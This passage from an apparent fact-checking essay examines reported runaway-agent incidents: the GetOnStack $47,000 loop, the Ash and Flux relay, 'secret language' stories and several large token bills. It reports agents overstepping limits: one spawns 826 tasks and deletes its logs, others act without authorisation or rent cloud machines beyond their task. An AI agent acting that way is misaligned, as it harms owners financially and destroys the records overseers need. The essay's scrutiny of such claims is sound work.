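which leaves $21,342 of the $47,000 unexplained. Okodi attributes the difference to infrastructure and computing costs that the original post didn't list. But the much larger infrastructure that the team built afterwards cost only about $800 a month, according to ZenML, so this explanation is hard to believe.

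*What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, Data Party THU's condensed republication of the post, says the system "ultimately" cost $47,000, which could include spending after the fourth week. Eight more days at that week's rate of about $2,630 a day would make up the difference, but the total would then cover more than the four weeks ZenML reports.

The timing is harder to reconcile with the headline figure. If the loop ended with the fourth week, all eleven days fell in weeks three and four, when the bills totaled $24,640. Even if the loop caused all of that spending, it cost only about half the headline figure.

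The rise in the bill from week three to week four looks like the effect of a loop. An eleven-day loop would have run for four days in week three and all seven days of week four. If it cost the same each day, the week-four bill would be 1.75 times the week-three bill. If it re-read an ever-longer thread, the ratio would be about 6.6. The reported ratio is about 3. A figure between the two is unsurprising, because *Green SARC* (2026), which derives the same growth for re-read threads, leaves open whether real traffic follows it. But the bill had already risen sevenfold from week one to week two, before an eleven-day loop could have started.

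### Could two agents spend that much?

Eleven days is 264 hours, so the headline figure works out at

$47,000 ÷ 264 ≈ $178 an hour.

Assume a price of $3 per million input tokens, which Anhaia lists for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents would then have had to read about 59 million tokens an hour. How fast they had to exchange messages depends on how much they read each time:

| Tokens read per call | Calls per hour | Time between calls |
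| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 5,934 | 0.6 seconds |
| 45,000 | 1,319 | 2.7 seconds |
| 200,000 | 297 | 12 seconds |

Two agents in one conversation have to wait for each other, and a long reply takes several seconds to write, so only the last row is realistic for a single pair. A context window of 200,000 tokens was common in 2025, and 200 messages of 1,000 tokens each would fill it. The pair would then have had to run continuously for about 78,000 calls with the window full.

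Caching makes the figure harder to reach. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, 68% of the tokens that agents read came from a cache. If the same share of the tokens read by GetOnStack's agents had been cached and billed at a tenth of the normal price, $178 would have bought about 153 million tokens, enough to fill the context window every 4.7 seconds.

For comparison, Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, ran 100 coding agents for 30 days, and they used 603 billion tokens at a cost of $1.3 million, according to daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens*. That is about 8.4 million tokens per agent per hour. GetOnStack's two agents together would have had to use as many tokens as seven of his agents.

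Many loops running at once would explain the spending better. If any customer's question could start a loop and no loop ended, the number of running loops would grow, and so would the bill. This is only a guess, and none of the retellings describes it.

Agents could run up a $47,000 bill in a loop. Hou and colleagues confirmed 68 unbounded loops in public code, about 65 of which could exhaust the owner's budget for model calls. But this doesn't show that GetOnStack's loop took place, and the company's own weekly bills contradict the claim that eleven days of it cost $47,000. The story is useful as a warning about missing limits, but it shouldn't be counted as a measured loss.

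### The nine days that were an hour

On their website, Shapira and colleagues have corrected the length of Ash and Flux's relay from nine days to an hour, but the nine-day figure still appears in the paper and in articles based on it.

The Decoder fairly summarizes the paper, reporting that the conversation lasted at least nine days and "burned through" roughly 60,000 tokens. BestHub's *When Claude and Kimi Run Real Systems* presents the same conversation as a disaster, describing it as a nine-day "dead-loop" that silently used up the tokens.

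It was a cheap disaster. At $3 per million, 60,000 tokens cost 18 cents.

The correction has had little chance of reaching people who saw the original claim. A person who finds the paper first sees no sign that the website contradicts it, and someone who reads only a news article would have to trace the claim back two steps to find the correction.

### Two "secret languages"

Stories about machines inventing their own language are older than language-model agents. In June 2017, Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook published *Deal or No Deal?*, a paper about programs that bargained over how to divide a few books, hats and balls. The programs learned English from thousands of negotiations between people, then practised against each other and scored points for good deals.

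The scoring did not reward readable English. When both programs kept learning from their practice games, their sentences turned into strings such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". The repetition may have meant something, such as how many balls a program wanted, but that was a guess. The researchers wanted programs that could bargain with people, so they let only one of the two keep learning.

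Some weeks later, the press reported that Facebook had shut down an AI in alarm because it had invented a language. The odd sentences were real, but the press made up the alarm. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, publicly objected that changing an experiment's settings is not the same as unplugging an AI.

Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko built GibberLink at a hackathon in London in February 2025, and a video of it drew millions of views. In the video, an agent phones a hotel about a wedding, the hotel's agent says that it is an AI too, and both switch from English to electronic chirps.

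Starkov and Pidkuiko had instructed both agents to switch to chirps when they believed the other side was an AI, so the agents didn't come up with the idea themselves. The chirps came from ggwave, an existing open-source program that sends text as sound, and anyone with a copy can decode them. The video also displays the text on screen.

Ggwave was also not much faster than talking. It sends 8 to 16 characters a second, and a person speaking 150 words a minute gets through about 15. The saving comes from not having to generate and recognise speech.

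The relay between Ash and Flux makes a useful comparison, because it contains a bit of everything:

| Case | What people staged | What people designed | What emerged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook's bargaining programs | Games over books, hats and balls | A score that ignored readable English | Garbled sentences |
| GibberLink | The call to the hotel | The switch and the sound code | At most, the wording of the messages |
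| Ash and Flux | The order to keep answering each other | The harness and its scheduled jobs | A coordination protocol that nobody had requested |

Only the last column tells us anything about what agents do unprompted, and even there the set-up did much of the work.

### Questions for a new report

These seven questions would have caught most of the trouble in the stories above, and in the Moltbook posts that people may have prompted:

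- Who saw it happen, and do all the articles go back to that one person?
- Has anyone published a log, an invoice or some other record?
- What had people told the agents to do, and did anyone keep prompting them?
- Do the dates, rates and totals agree with each other?
- Which details are missing from the earliest account?
- Does the source sell a remedy?
- Has the original author corrected anything since?

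A bad answer to one of these questions doesn't discredit a report. For example, Eisen was the only witness to the booksellers' daily prices, but anyone can test his published figures against the two pricing rules.

### A $50,000 hour

Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (21 September 2026) describes an agent at a global financial company that was correcting errors in the accounts when it reached a damaged entry. The tool for handling the entry failed, and the agent kept trying. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 paid calls, cost the company about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions.

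Churchill's account is secondhand. The case comes from a report by Google Cloud and its security firm Mandiant, which the news site Help Net Security later covered. Mandiant investigates incidents for its clients, so its staff could well have seen the records, which makes the report stronger evidence than Kusireddy's post. But Churchill doesn't name the client, so outsiders can't ask it about the incident, and Google Cloud and Mandiant both sell security services.

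The reported figures work out to more than four calls a second, at about $3.33 a call. At $3 per million tokens, each call would have needed about 1.1 million input tokens. One agent waiting for each answer couldn't make four calls of that size a second. Either many calls ran in parallel or most of the money went on something other than reading text, such as a paid data service. Churchill describes the calls only as "high-cost".

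There is no sign of a hidden human, and Churchill says no attacker was involved. If the account is accurate, this was a serious failure by an agent with no spending limit. But it involved only one agent, so it doesn't belong in a count of runaway interactions.

### Why true incidents stay out of sight

*Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon overspent by $1.8 million on a failed project using Claude, and that nobody noticed for nearly five months. Whatever caused the overspending, a loop in a budget that size could go undetected for just as long, and a company can't report a loss it doesn't know about.

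The people affected may know even less. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* that by early October 2026 OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and was spending half a million dollars a day going through 50 petabytes of data. Presumably some of those organisations had noticed nothing until OpenAI warned them.

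Some reports are hard to check because the records are gone. Cross's *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (2026) describes a coding agent that started 826 further tasks from a single prompt on 10 July. The agent used an estimated $78,000 of tokens and deleted most of the logs. Even an owner who wanted to prove what happened might not be able to.

Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, lost about $1,000 to an agent over one weekend and told Fortune that it was "not that much" (Lichtenberg, *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, 2026). His report is easier to check than the famous one because he gave his name and his company's. Most managers would probably fix the setting after such a small loss without announcing it.

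Providers may also forgive part of the bill. In May 2026, an agent that was supposed to scan DN42, a hobbyists' computer network, rented five large machines from Amazon's cloud service and ran up a $6,531.30 bill in a day. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) reports that Amazon reduced this to $1,894. The owner had asked the DN42 community for donations to cover the cost, but a company that could afford the bill would have had no reason to tell anyone about it.
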